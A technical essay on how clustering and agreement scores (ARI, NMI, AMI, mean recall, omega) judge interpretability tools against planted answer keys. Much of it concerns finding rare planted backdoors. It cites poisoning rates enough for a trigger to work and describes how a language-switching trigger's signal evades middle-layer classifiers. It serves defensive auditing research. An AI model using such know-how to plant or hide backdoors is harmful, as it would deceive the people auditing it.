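Circuits can pass behavioral tests for the wrong reasons too. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that would reproduce the fly network's responses to eight clips while every other connection carried its average signal over the same clip. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But three of those sets contained a path from the light-sensitive cells to the part of the network that reads out motion, and the other 13 relied on information from the averages. Comparing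 the sets with a known circuit, or checking whether they connected the input to the output, would have exposed the problem.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar shortcut in IOI. Some changes to how they replaced the missing signals helped a circuit reproduce more of GPT-2's errors. Shifting the circuit's output toward the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, reproduced at least as many errors without adding anything to the explanation. They therefore treat error reproduction as necessary for a good circuit but not sufficient.

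Scoring against planted labels can also reveal a tool's contribution when prediction accuracy barely changes. Zhong and colleagues calculated F1 between the fields named in each agent's guess and the fields in the planted rule. For rules that check four fields, relevance patching raised prediction accuracy from 57.2% to 60.8%, but it raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%. The agents had learned much more about which fields mattered, but they still couldn't work out the exact thresholds from ten examples. The tool therefore adds little for someone forecasting the model's decisions but a lot for someone checking whether the model secretly takes a forbidden field into account, a benefit that the prediction score alone would barely show.

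## When the planted mechanism is rare

A backdoor in a model may run on only a few inputs in a thousand. Whether a score reflects that mechanism depends on how much weight the score gives to small groups.

In a constructed example, a researcher runs a backdoored model on 1,000 inputs, 20 of which contain the trigger. A tool that puts all 1,000 in one group has found nothing, but its grouping differs from the key on only 19,600 of the 499,500 pairs, so its Rand index is 0.96. Its ARI and NMI are both 0, so they reveal the failure in this easiest case. They help much less when a tool finds the common mechanisms and misses the rare one.

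### Two tools and one backdoor

In another constructed case, the 980 clean inputs use two benign mechanisms, A and B, with 490 inputs each, and the 20 triggered inputs use the backdoor, C. Tool X separates A's inputs from B's perfectly but groups the backdoor's inputs with A's. Tool Y gives the backdoor's inputs their own group but swaps 10% of A's inputs with 10% of B's.

| Planted mechanism | X, group 1 | X, group 2 | Y, group 1 | Y, group 2 | Y, group 3 |
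|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 490 | 0 | 441 | 49 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 490 | 49 | 441 | 0 |
| C (backdoor) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

| Score | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| NMI | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| AMI | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Mean recall per mechanism | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Tool X scores much higher than Tool Y on ARI, NMI and AMI, although only Tool Y found the backdoor. Mean recall, the plain average of the matched shares behind Gagolewski's normalized clustering accuracy, ranks Tool Y first. The shares are 1, 1 and 0 for Tool X and 0.9, 0.9 and 1 for Tool Y, so normalized clustering accuracy is also higher for Tool Y, at 0.9 compared with 0.5.

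The first three scores are working as intended. Tool X misplaces 20 inputs, while Tool Y misplaces 98. Knowing an input's group leaves 0.12 bits of uncertainty about its mechanism with Tool X and 0.46 bits with Tool Y. Tool X is therefore the better guide to a typical input, but it isn't necessarily better for a backdoor search.

Tool Y overtakes Tool X on ARI only if it swaps at most 10 of the 980 benign inputs, five each way, and on AMI only if it swaps at most six. Missing all 20 backdoor inputs therefore lowers both scores less than misplacing a dozen benign ones.

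Less extreme imbalances also affect ARI. Warrens and van der Hoef give an example with two groups of 20 items and two groups of eight. If a clustering gets the large groups right and mixes the two small ones evenly, ARI is 0.90. If it gets the small groups right and mixes the two large ones evenly, ARI is 0.36. The same kind of mistake lowers the score more in the large groups because ARI counts pairs of items, and a group of 20 contains 190 pairs while a group of eight contains 28. Warrens and van der Hoef also show in *Understanding information theoretic measures for comparing clusterings* (2019) that unequal group sizes affect normalized mutual information.

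### Choosing between ARI and AMI

In *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015), Romano and colleagues advise switching from ARI to AMI when the key has some small groups. They note that guidance on the choice was sparse, and people often reported both.

They derive the advice from a family of scores that includes ARI and AMI. The family uses Tsallis entropy, a generalization of ordinary entropy with an adjustable exponent q:

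H_q = (1 − Σ p^q) / (q − 1),

where p is the share of items in each group. The information that the key and the tool's answer share is then

I_q = H_q(key) + H_q(tool) − H_q(key, tool),

where the last term treats every non-empty cell of the contingency table as a group of its own. Subtracting the chance average and rescaling, as for AMI, gives a score called AMI_q. As q approaches 1, H_q becomes ordinary entropy and AMI_q becomes AMI. At q = 2, H_q is the probability that two random draws come from different groups, and AMI_q is exactly ARI.

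The exponent controls how strongly large groups dominate, because squaring shrinks a small share by a much larger factor than a large one. In the example with Tools X and Y, the backdoor accounts for 2% of the inputs and 10% of the key's entropy, but only 0.08% of the pairs that share a mechanism, so AMI gives it over a hundred times as much weight as ARI does.

That extra weight can improve a ranking. *Enhanced spatial clustering of single-molecule localizations with graph neural networks*, a microscopy paper, compares two hypothetical methods on 1,000 background points and 20 clusters of 50 points each. Method A finds the right number of clusters but assigns 20% of the background to them and loses 10% of the clustered points. Method B assigns only 10% of the background to clusters, but it loses 18% of the clustered points and splits half of the clusters in two. The paper reports an ARI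 of 0.62 and an AMI of 0.70 for method A. If method B's errors are spread evenly, its ARI would be about 0.65 and its AMI about 0.66. AMI therefore ranks method A higher, as the advice would predict, while ARI ranks method B higher even though it describes the clusters worse.

But the advice doesn't help with Tools X and Y, where AMI gives nearly the same result as NMI. In the microscopy example, the small groups together contain half the points and account for 84% of the key's entropy. A single backdoor in 2% of the inputs makes up a much smaller share of the total, even after AMI increases its weight.

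Lowering q further doesn't help either. At q = 0.5, Tool X scores 0.91 and Tool Y 0.55. A lower q gives more weight to every small cell in the table, including those that hold the benign inputs Tool Y swapped. At q = 0, H_q just counts groups, regardless of their shares. Tool X fills three cells of the table, as many as a perfect answer would, while Tool Y fills five.

Following the advice can even make things worse. Suppose Tool Y swaps only eight benign inputs, four each way. It then scores higher than Tool X on ARI (0.97 to 0.96) but lower on AMI (0.940 to 0.943). This happens because AMI divides by the average of the two entropies. Tool X merges the backdoor with A, which lowers homogeneity but leaves completeness at 1, so the average reduces its penalty, whereas Tool Y's swaps lower both.

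The evidence on how much this matters outside constructed tables comes from clustering. Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2021), in *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices*, ran eight clustering algorithms on 16 datasets and used each score to rank pairs of algorithms. ARI and NMI ranked the pair in opposite orders in 15.7% of the comparisons. They also compared two algorithms for a news site that groups articles into events, where merging two events can hide an important one from readers, much as Tool X's merger hides the backdoor. One algorithm scored higher on AMI (0.78 against 0.75) and the other scored higher on ARI (0.62 against 0.60). In a live test, users preferred the one with the higher ARI. Gösgens and colleagues don't attribute this to group sizes, and it is only one test, but it is a reason not to treat AMI as the safe default.

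### Giving every mechanism the same weight

One remedy is to score each mechanism separately and average the scores with equal weight. Warrens and van der Hoef propose this for ARI. They average the groups' chance-corrected pair scores in this way, once over the planted groups and once over the found groups, and take the harmonic mean of the two averages. In their example with groups of 20 and 8, this gives 0.60 when the small groups are mixed up and 0.63 when the large ones are, while ordinary ARI gives 0.90 and 0.36.

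But it still ranks Tool X above Tool Y, by 0.96 to 0.77. The backdoor's own pair score under Tool X is a perfect 1, because that score measures only whether the tool split up the planted group, and all 20 of the backdoor's inputs stayed together inside A's group. The merger shows up only in the score of the found group that contains both A and C, which is 0.85. Warrens and van der Hoef warn that nobody has studied these variants thoroughly and that they may have hidden limitations. This appears to be one, and it is serious for backdoor searches, because a tool that misses a backdoor will usually leave its inputs inside a larger group.

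Mean recall avoids the problem because it requires a group for each mechanism. One-to-one matching pairs A with group 1 of Tool X's answer, so no group is left for C.

Another option is to keep ARI but reweight the table. Multiplying the backdoor's row by 24.5 gives every mechanism 490 inputs. Half of Tool X's group 1 then belongs to the backdoor. ARI becomes 0.57 for Tool X and 0.82 for Tool Y, and NMI becomes 0.73 and 0.80. Biologists face the same difficulty when they sort single cells into types and some types are rare. *DR-GEM enables self-supervised machine learning for single-cell embeddings and annotations* reports balanced versions of ARI, AMI, homogeneity and completeness that weight each true class equally.

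Equal weighting makes the score noisier. With three mechanisms, one misplaced backdoor input changes mean recall by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for a misplaced benign input. If a tool recovers 18 of the 20 triggered inputs, its true recall could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. Equal weighting also makes the score depend on how many benign mechanisms are in the key, since each additional one reduces the backdoor's share of the average.

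There is also no deeper reason to weight mechanisms equally. A backdoor that leaks passwords matters more than an equally rare quirk of punctuation. Equal weighting is still a guess about importance, though a better one than weighting by squared size when a rare mechanism could do great harm.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose the key has only two groups, 20 triggered inputs and 980 clean ones, and two tools try to identify the triggered ones. The first tool flags all 20, along with 20 clean inputs. The second flags ten triggered inputs and no clean ones.

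| | Flags 40 inputs | Flags 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on triggered inputs | 100% | 50% |
| Precision | 50% | 100% |
| ARI | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| NMI | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mean recall | 0.99 | 0.75 |

ARI, NMI and F1 are nearly the same for the two tools, although one misses half of the triggered inputs and the other misses none. Mean recall is clearly higher for the tool that flags 40 inputs.

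Which tool an auditor needs depends on the job. For working out what the trigger is, ten triggered examples with no false alarms may be at least as useful as 20 mixed with 20 false alarms. For removing poisoned examples from training data, the auditor needs the tool that flags 40 examples, because the other would leave ten triggered examples behind, about 1% of the data. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting poisoned training images, found that poisoning 0.3% of an unbalanced image set could be enough for the trigger to work more than 95% of the time.

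Weighing the two kinds of error is a better way to choose between the tools than any score in the table. The tool that flags 40 inputs raises 20 false alarms, and the tool that flags ten misses ten triggered inputs, so the first is better whenever a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. That condition is easily met when an auditor can inspect a flagged input in a minute.

Mean recall also falls only slightly when false alarms increase. If the tool with full recall flagged 200 clean inputs instead of 20, its mean recall would still be 0.90, well above 0.75. But only 9% of the inputs it flagged would be triggered, and its ARI would drop to 0.10. In a large enough test, an auditor would spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

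### Imbalance and the tools themselves

So far the tools' answers have been fixed and only the scores have varied. Lin and colleagues found that imbalance can also make the tools work worse. They took MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and shrank nine of the ten classes to one smaller size. They added a trigger to some images from the small classes and relabeled those images as the large class. The table shows how two existing detectors performed as the ratio between the largest and smallest class sizes grew. Activation clustering groups images by the activations they produce in the network, so it closely resembles the interpretability tools that partition inputs. SCALE-UP checks whether a prediction stays the same when the image's pixel values are multiplied.

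| Class size ratio | Activation clustering: poisoned images caught | Activation clustering: clean images flagged | SCALE-UP: poisoned images caught | SCALE-UP: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8% | 10.4% | 98.9% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 57.2% | 8.9% | 100.0% | 56.8% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.8% | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

At a ratio of 100, SCALE-UP flagged every poisoned image but also 84% of the clean ones, so recall alone would have been misleading. At a ratio of 200, both detectors flagged almost nothing. Their plain accuracy would still have been high, because a detector that flags nothing is right about every clean image.

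Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to detectors that rely on properties of the whole dataset, such as its clusters or a single global threshold, because the large classes dominate those properties. Their own method tests each image separately by adding random noise to it several times and measuring how much the network's predicted probabilities change. A trigger pushes the network firmly toward one class, so the predictions for a poisoned image tend to change less than those for a clean one. The method flags any image whose predictions change less than a threshold set using a small collection of clean images.

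Lin and colleagues tested the detectors against ten kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. As the class size ratio rose from 2 to 100, activation clustering's average catch rate fell from 37% to 15%, while the new method's fell from 91% to 71%. Judging images one at a time evidently helped, but the new method was still affected by imbalance. Its threshold was set to flag about 5% of clean images, but at a ratio of 100 it flagged an average of 13%. If 1% of the images were poisoned, only about one in 20 flagged images would actually be poisoned.

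This evidence is indirect because Lin and colleagues varied the sizes of the image classes, not the share of inputs with a trigger, and looked for poisoned data rather than mechanisms inside a network. A tool that groups a language model's inputs could still fail in the same way, since giving 20 inputs in 1,000 their own group may improve the clustering very little when the number of groups is limited.

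### Testing at a realistic rate

Researchers choose how many triggers to plant in a test set, so they could avoid the scoring problem by using equal numbers of triggered and benign inputs. If Tools X and Y made errors at the same rates on 490 triggered inputs as on 20, their ordinary ARIs would match those from the reweighted table, 0.57 and 0.82.

But there is little reason to expect the same error rates. Activation clustering caught 62% of poisoned images when the classes were nearly balanced and 0.1% when they were very unequal. A researcher who tested it only on nearly balanced data would recommend a tool that finds almost nothing when people need it. Reweighting the table after the test is better than balancing the data beforehand, because the tool still has to find the backdoor among many more benign inputs. Reweighting adds noise, and the best remedy is a larger test at the same trigger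 rate. A test of 10,000 inputs at a 2% trigger rate includes 200 triggered ones, which narrows the plausible range around a recall of 90% from 70–97% to about 85–93%.

The simplest approach is often to report the rare mechanism on its own. Alongside its balanced scores, the DR-GEM paper reports, for rare cell types, the share of rare cells that the method detects and the share of other cells that it correctly leaves out. For a backdoor, as for circuit edges, precision is more informative than the share of clean inputs correctly left out.

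The researcher also has to decide in advance which of the groups a tool finds counts as the backdoor group. If any group is eligible, Tool X has 100% recall, because all 20 triggered inputs are in group 1, but only 4% precision, because that group has 510 inputs. Tool Y gets 100% on both.

Scores for the backdoor alone don't measure how well a tool separates the benign mechanisms. A tool that isolated the backdoor but merged A and B would score perfectly. That is acceptable in a backdoor search, but mapping the whole model also requires ARI or AMI. Reporting the rare mechanism alone also requires knowing which one it is. With a planted backdoor the researcher knows this, but the tool must not be given that information. If the researcher picks the group that best fits the planted trigger, the score measures whether the tool produced a group for the backdoor, not whether an auditor who had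 never seen the trigger would have noticed that group.

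## When the tool and the answer key divide the model at different levels of detail

A researcher who plants a mechanism also decides where it begins and ends. In a network built to add numbers, the answer key could list addition as one mechanism, or list summing digits and carrying as two. If the key lists only addition and a tool returns the two parts separately, the tool has not combined parts of different mechanisms, but its ARI, NMI and AMI scores would still be lower. This is a granularity mismatch, and it can also occur when a tool merges mechanisms that the key separates.

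### Pure groups, merged groups and noisy groups

In a constructed example, 400 components form four planted mechanisms of 100 each. One tool splits each mechanism into ten groups of ten. Another merges the mechanisms in pairs. A third returns four groups of 100, each with 70 components from one mechanism and ten from each of the others.

| Tool's answer | ARI | NMI | AMI | Homogeneity | Completeness |
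|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pure groups of ten | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Mechanisms merged in pairs | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Four groups, 70% correct | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The pure splitting scores well below the noisy grouping on ARI and well above it on NMI. Each planted mechanism contains 4,950 pairs of components, and dividing it into ten groups of ten keeps only 450 of them together, so the splitting tool separates 91% of the pairs even though none of its groups mixes mechanisms. The noisy tool keeps 52% of the pairs together. The splitting tool scores higher on NMI because its groups identify every component's mechanism, while the noisy tool's groups leave 1.36 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty.

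ARI penalizes splitting too heavily and NMI too lightly. Splitting each mechanism into just four pure groups of 25 lowers ARI to 0.32, below the noisy tool's score. NMI gives 0.38 to a tool that leaves all 400 components separate, so a tool that found nothing also beats the noisy one. AMI rises sensibly with group size, from 0 for that tool to 0.21 for pure groups of two and 0.51 for pure groups of ten.

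Merging still does better than splitting on all three scores here. That seems wrong for someone looking for an unknown mechanism, because they can join pure groups later, but nothing in a merged group shows where to divide it. Homogeneity and completeness at least show whether the tool merged or split the groups.

Scores computed from this four-way key can't show whether the ten parts of a mechanism are real, because a tool that found ten actual subroutines would produce the same contingency table as one that cut the mechanism into ten random pieces.

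### Latents spread along a curve

SAEs often split a continuously varying concept across several latents. The days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle in a language model's activations, and an SAE may use a different latent for each stretch of it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* using planted manifolds, which are smooth curves and surfaces. They used six instances each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each sample was a 128-dimensional vector, formed by adding one point from each of four manifolds.

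A circle lies in a plane, so two latents could in principle represent all of it, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. But their SAEs had 512 latents for 48 manifolds, more than ten per manifold, which is enough to tile a manifold with latents that each cover one region. They distinguish two forms of tiling: shattering, where the latents overlap little, and dilution, where many redundant latents fire at each point.

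Latents that tile one manifold are hard to group. They may point in different directions, so comparing directions doesn't work, and in the case of shattering they hardly ever fire together. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics, to the pattern of which latents are on and off:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i),

where s_i is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if not, and the first sum runs over all pairs. The term h_i accounts for how often a latent fires. The coupling J_ij is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they avoid each other, given what all the other latents are doing. A standard community-detection algorithm then groups latents with strong couplings of either sign.

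The coupling matrix had clean blocks that lined up with the planted manifolds when about 8 to 16 latents were active per sample. With fewer active latents, manifolds shared latents and the blocks were weak, and with more, the blocks broke up. Bhalla and colleagues show the match in plots and give no ARI or NMI, so the experiment is good evidence that the grouping can work but doesn't measure how many latents ended up in the wrong group.

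If they had scored it, the choice of key would have changed the result a lot. Suppose each manifold had ten latents and the tool recovered all 48 groups perfectly. Scored against a key that lists only the eight types, the tool would get an ARI of 0.24 and an NMI of 0.70. The 48-way key is the right one here because the data-generating procedure switches each manifold on and off separately.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring whether latents in Llama 3.1 8B belong together, using three latents each for colors, days and temperature. Two measures separated the three concepts most cleanly: Ising couplings and the rate at which one latent fires when another does. Similarity of direction failed to separate them. The test used only nine latents, and the SAEs in this model were mostly in the dilution regime, where positive and negative couplings mix. The researchers regard grouping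 latents after training as a workaround.

### When the coarser answer is cheaper

An SAE can also be too coarse. In feature absorption, as Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the term, a parent concept such as fruit and its children, such as apple and banana, collapse into one shared direction. They derive when this should happen. Each planted child is a parent direction v plus its own residual direction r_i, scaled by α, and all these directions have length 1 and are at right angles. If k children are active, the activation is

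x = k·v + α Σ r_i.

Suppose an SAE pays for its squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for every active latent. There are two pure strategies:

- One latent per child reconstructs x exactly and costs λk.
- A single parent latent misses all the residuals and costs α²k + λ.

The parent latent has a lower loss than the child latents when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), where k is the number of active children. This threshold is 2α² for two active children and approaches α² as k grows. The SAE can therefore learn the same planted features as children or as a parent, depending on the sparsity penalty, and neither result is a mistake under its objective. The parent would still be scored as a failure if the answer key listed only the children.

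In 30 synthetic settings, the switch came within 5.3% of the predicted penalty. This mostly confirms the algebra, because the check computes the loss of each strategy directly. The SAEs that Zhang and colleagues trained are a better test. They switched within one step of the predicted sparsity setting in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four cases, all with 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside child residuals, a mixture that neither a parent-only nor a child-only key describes.

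The researchers then looked for the same structure in SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, using families of nouns from the WordNet dictionary. Their preregistered score used the top latent for individual items, but it depended mostly on family size, with a baseline of 1/K for a family of K children. They switched to scoring whole families by how much more closely the SAE's directions matched the parent than the average child. This gap followed the order the theory predicts, with partial correlations of −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11 after controlling for family size.

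Adding the parent's direction to the activations made the parent category's name more likely, but adding a child's direction produced the same median shift. This intervention confirmed that the family's directions affect the model's behavior, but it didn't settle which level the model uses.

### Assembling mechanisms from pieces of weights

Some tools are designed to produce pieces smaller than a mechanism. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, break each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, trained so that any one input needs as few of them as possible. Since a mechanism may need several of these pieces, possibly in different layers, someone has to group them afterward. Bushnaq and colleagues left this step implicit because they knew the groups in their toy models.

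One of these models stores five features in two dimensions and then passes them through an identity matrix, which changes nothing. The method found seven pieces, one for each feature and two that add up to the identity matrix. Many other pairs have the same sum, so only the sum is meaningful. For the five features, the researchers report an average cosine similarity of 1.000 between each planted direction and its best-matching piece. This score doesn't penalize extra pieces, so it doesn't measure whether the method and the answer key divide the model at the same level of detail.

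In another model, 50 neurons compute 100 functions, and Bushnaq and colleagues were at first unsure of the ground truth. The output matrix could have contained one mechanism per function or a single mechanism for all of them. An earlier method had returned 100 components, but theirs returned 50 pieces that were active together, and they concluded that the matrix is a single mechanism. They give other reasons, such as a closer match to the original weights, and the conclusion may well be right. But they used the tool's output to help decide the answer key, so the agreement between the two is weak evidence for the tool.

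ARI would depend entirely on the grouping step. A constructed version of this case has 100 input pieces, each its own mechanism, and 50 output pieces that together form one mechanism. If the tool leaves all 150 pieces separate, its ARI is 0 and its NMI is 0.85. If it groups the 50 output pieces together and leaves the input pieces separate, both scores are 1.

For language models nobody knows the groups in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a successor method to a model with 67 million parameters and introduced an explicit rule for grouping the pieces. The rule looks for the grouping with the lowest description cost,

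cost = Σ s_i (log₂ k + α r_i),

where k is the number of groups, s_i is how often group i is active, and r_i is the number of rank-one pieces in it. The first term is the number of bits needed to name an active group. The second is the cost of describing its weights. (This α is unrelated to the one in *HiPACE*.) Merging two groups means fewer names to send, but the merged group counts as active whenever either part is, so its description often includes pieces that the input didn't need.

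The setting α controls the level of detail. For two equally common pieces, the researchers work out that merging lowers the cost roughly when

α < (c / (1 − c)) · (log₂ k) / 2,

where c is the share of the first piece's active inputs on which the second is active too. With 10,000 groups, an α of 1 would merge the two if c is above 13%, while an α of 10 would require 60%. The rule needs no answer key, but someone still has to choose α. In practice, Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used the grouping, because they could usually interpret single pieces.

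They also tested whether their method splits features more finely when it has more pieces available. They compared it with transcoders, which imitate a layer of the model with sparse latents. Of the latents in a small transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in a transcoder eight times as large, compared with 2.7% for their own method over the same range of sizes. But a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and when they reran their method with different random seeds, the average best match was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. Part of the low splitting rate may therefore come from pieces that match nothing.

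The researchers doubt that such a model has a single correct set of mechanisms, and suggest that many decompositions may be equally good. If so, we could learn little about the tool from a low score against any one of them.

### Checking whether a split is real

Rai and colleagues' clustering of examples gives a way to judge a split without assuming that the key has the right level of detail. They ran their method on about 1,000 GPT-2 prompts from the IOI task and a task of continuing a repeated sequence. It returned seven clusters, four containing only IOI prompts and three containing only repeated-sequence prompts. Homogeneity is 1 against a key with two tasks, because no cluster mixes the two. If the clusters within each task were equal in size, ARI would be 0.29 and NMI would be 0.53.

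Each task came in three variants. The IOI prompts had two people, three people or letters in place of names, and the sequences repeated units of two, three or four tokens. In a separate experiment, Rai and colleagues found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it still worked on the others. On GPT-2, each sequence variant's circuit also worked on the other two, which suggests a single mechanism. The three sequence clusters also each mixed units of different lengths, so dividing the sequences into three clusters looks unnecessary.

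The IOI split is easier to defend than the sequence split. Of the seven pairs of IOI variants compared on GPT-2, none transferred in both directions, though six transferred in one direction, which could mean one mechanism contains the other. The IOI clusters also partly followed the variants: one held mostly three-person prompts, another held two-person prompts, and two held letter prompts. But a circuit from one of the two letter clusters wasn't especially faithful on letter prompts. Still, ARI against the two-task key would penalize both splits for the same reason, although the transfer tests support the IOI split much better.

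### Mechanisms that share parts

A planted backdoor may reuse components that the model already had, so those components may not have the one correct place that splitting and merging both assume. The Gaperon language models contain a harmless backdoor from pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase switches their output from English to French, and a second phrase switches it to German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads by how much each one carried the trigger's effect, and separately by how much each carried the language of ordinary text.

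Across three model sizes, the two rankings shared three to six of their top ten heads, a Jaccard similarity of 0.18 to 0.43. Random sets would average less than 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over existing language components instead of forming its own circuit.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model and found more separation. Attention heads in early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position of the text. Through much of the middle and later layers, classifiers trained to tell French from English activations label the triggered text as English, yet corrupting the last position at any of those layers removes the trigger's effect. The MLP in the final layer then turns the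 signal into French output and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a signal traveling in a subspace at right angles to the model's natural French direction. But they note that the natural direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden, so the subspace may have no stable direction to be at right angles to. The classifiers' failure is good evidence that the signal doesn't look like ordinary French in those layers, but weaker evidence that it has a dedicated subspace.

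The two results are compatible. A head can handle several signals, so two mechanisms can share heads and still use different directions within the activations. A key that lists heads would have to show this overlap, which a partition of heads can't do because it puts each head in only one group. A key that lists directions might show two separate mechanisms for part of the computation and a shared one at the end.

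The omega index, which Linda Collins and Clyde Dent proposed in 1988, extends ARI to overlapping groups. For each pair of items, it counts how many groups contain both, once in the key and once in the tool's answer, and the two agree on the pair if the counts are equal. The index is

ω = (A − E) / (1 − E),

where A is the share of pairs with equal counts and E is the share expected by chance. To get E, one multiplies the share of pairs with count j in the key by the share with count j in the answer, and adds up the products over all j. If no groups overlap, the result is exactly ARI.

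In a constructed example, a trigger mechanism and a language mechanism each use ten heads and share five, for 15 heads in total. The last column adds the other 1,009 heads of a 1,024-head model, which neither the key nor the tool assigns to either mechanism.

| Tool's answer | Omega on 15 heads | Omega on 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Two overlapping groups | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared heads placed with the trigger only | 0.38 | 0.74 |
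| Shared heads in a third group | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The omega index correctly gives a perfect score only to the overlapping answer, but its scores in the other rows are less convincing. The answer with a separate third group shows exactly which heads are unusual, yet it gets the lowest score. Including a thousand irrelevant heads also raises both imperfect scores considerably, so a paper should state which components it counted.

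NMI also has versions for overlapping groups. One treats each group as a yes-or-no label on every item and compares it with the most informative group in the other grouping. But when the key names its mechanisms, precision and recall for each one are easier to interpret. The tool that placed the shared heads with the trigger has 100% precision on both mechanisms, and its recall is 100% on the trigger and 50% on language, which fully describes its error.

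### Scoring across levels

Many grouping methods build a tree, joining small groups into larger ones step by step, so a researcher can score every level. If the splitting tool in the 400-component example joined its groups correctly at each step, its ARI would be 0.13 with 40 groups, 0.60 with eight, 1 with four and 0.50 with two. The ARI of 1 shows that each fine group lay within one of the answer key's groups. The noisy tool's groups can't recover in this way, and joining them in pairs lowers its ARI from 0.36 to 0.18.

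Reporting only the highest point of such a curve inflates the score, because the researcher uses the answer key to choose that point. In the earlier example with ten neurons, random splits average an ARI of 0, but the best of five independent splits averages 0.19. Levels of one tree resemble one another, so the inflation would usually be smaller than for independent splits.

A fair comparison gives the random baseline the same advantage. When Rai and colleagues took the number of clusters from the key, they gave their random splits the same number. Researchers can also choose the level on one set of data and test it on another. For *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues chose their family score using 50 families and fixed it before testing new ones. The correlations on the new families were slightly weaker, at −0.61 and −0.91. A researcher with several planted models could choose α or the number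 of groups on some of them and report scores only on the rest.

Merging a tool's groups before scoring is riskier. The simplest rule assigns each found group to the planted mechanism that most of its components come from. This gives the 40 pure groups a perfect score, as it should, but it also rewards small, meaningless groups. In the same example, random groups of ten would have 42% of components in the right mechanism, random pairs 62%, and single components 100%, because the rule uses the answer key to decide which groups to merge. If the tool merges its own groups, by Ising couplings or description length, the result is part of its answer and the tool should get credit for it.

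One-sided scores penalize mixing but not splitting. Homogeneity corrected for chance, which is AMI with the key's entropy in place of the average of the two entropies, is 1 for the pure groups of ten, 0.50 for the merged mechanisms and 0.32 for the noisy groups. It is also 1 for 200 pure pairs, which would be tedious to inspect, and is undefined if every component is in its own group. It suits cases where extra groups do little harm, as long as the paper also reports how many groups the tool returned.

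The most informative remedy is to plant a hierarchy and score the tool against each level. If each of the four mechanisms had ten planted parts, a tool that found all 40 parts would have an ARI of 1 on the finer key and 0.13 on the coarser one. A tool that cut each mechanism into ten random pieces would also score 0.13 on the coarser key, but only about 0.07 on the finer one, so only the finer key distinguishes the two tools. Planting a hierarchy requires control over the parts as well as the whole, which is feasible in synthetic activations and compiled programs. In a fine-tuned model organism, gradient descent determines the parts, so no finer key exists.

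## What counts as agreement by chance

Even random groups share some information with the answer key. If a tool randomly divides the 400 components from the earlier example, which has four planted mechanisms of 100, into 200 pairs, its expected homogeneity is 0.62 and its expected NMI is 0.26. That NMI is not far below the 0.32 of the noisy tool that got 70% of the components right. About a quarter of the random pairs come from a single mechanism, which leaves no uncertainty about which mechanism each component belongs to. A mixed pair leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, down from 2. Random groups of 100 would have an expected NMI below 0.01. The expected ARI is 0 for both the pairs and the groups of 100.

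The level of agreement that scores zero depends on the null model. Researchers who report these scores almost never explain why they chose theirs.

### Which random answers to average over

Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, work out the chance correction for three rules:

- Shuffling, the rule behind ordinary ARI and AMI, keeps the size of every group.
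- Fixing the number of groups makes every partition into that many groups equally likely, whatever the group sizes.
- Drawing from all partitions fixes nothing except the number of items.

The researcher also has to decide whether to randomize both the key and the tool's answer or only the tool's answer. This choice makes no difference under shuffling, but it does under the other two rules.

For the Rand index, the correction needs only the probability p that a random answer puts a given pair together. One can count such answers by setting one item of the pair aside, partitioning the rest, and then adding it to its partner's group. With k groups, p is therefore S(n − 1, k)/S(n, k), where S(n, k) is the number of ways to divide n items into k groups. This is close to 1/k when n is large. Over all partitions, p is B(n − 1)/B(n), where B(n) is the total number of partitions of n items. If the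 key stays fixed and puts a share s of all pairs together, the expected Rand index is

E[RI] = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − s).

The table applies these rules to the tool from earlier sections that placed eight of ten neurons correctly. Its Rand index is 0.64 throughout.

| Random answers | Expected Rand index | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, group sizes fixed | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Any two groups, key fixed | 0.50 | 0.29 |
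| Any partition, key fixed | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Any partition, key random too | 0.70 | −0.19 |

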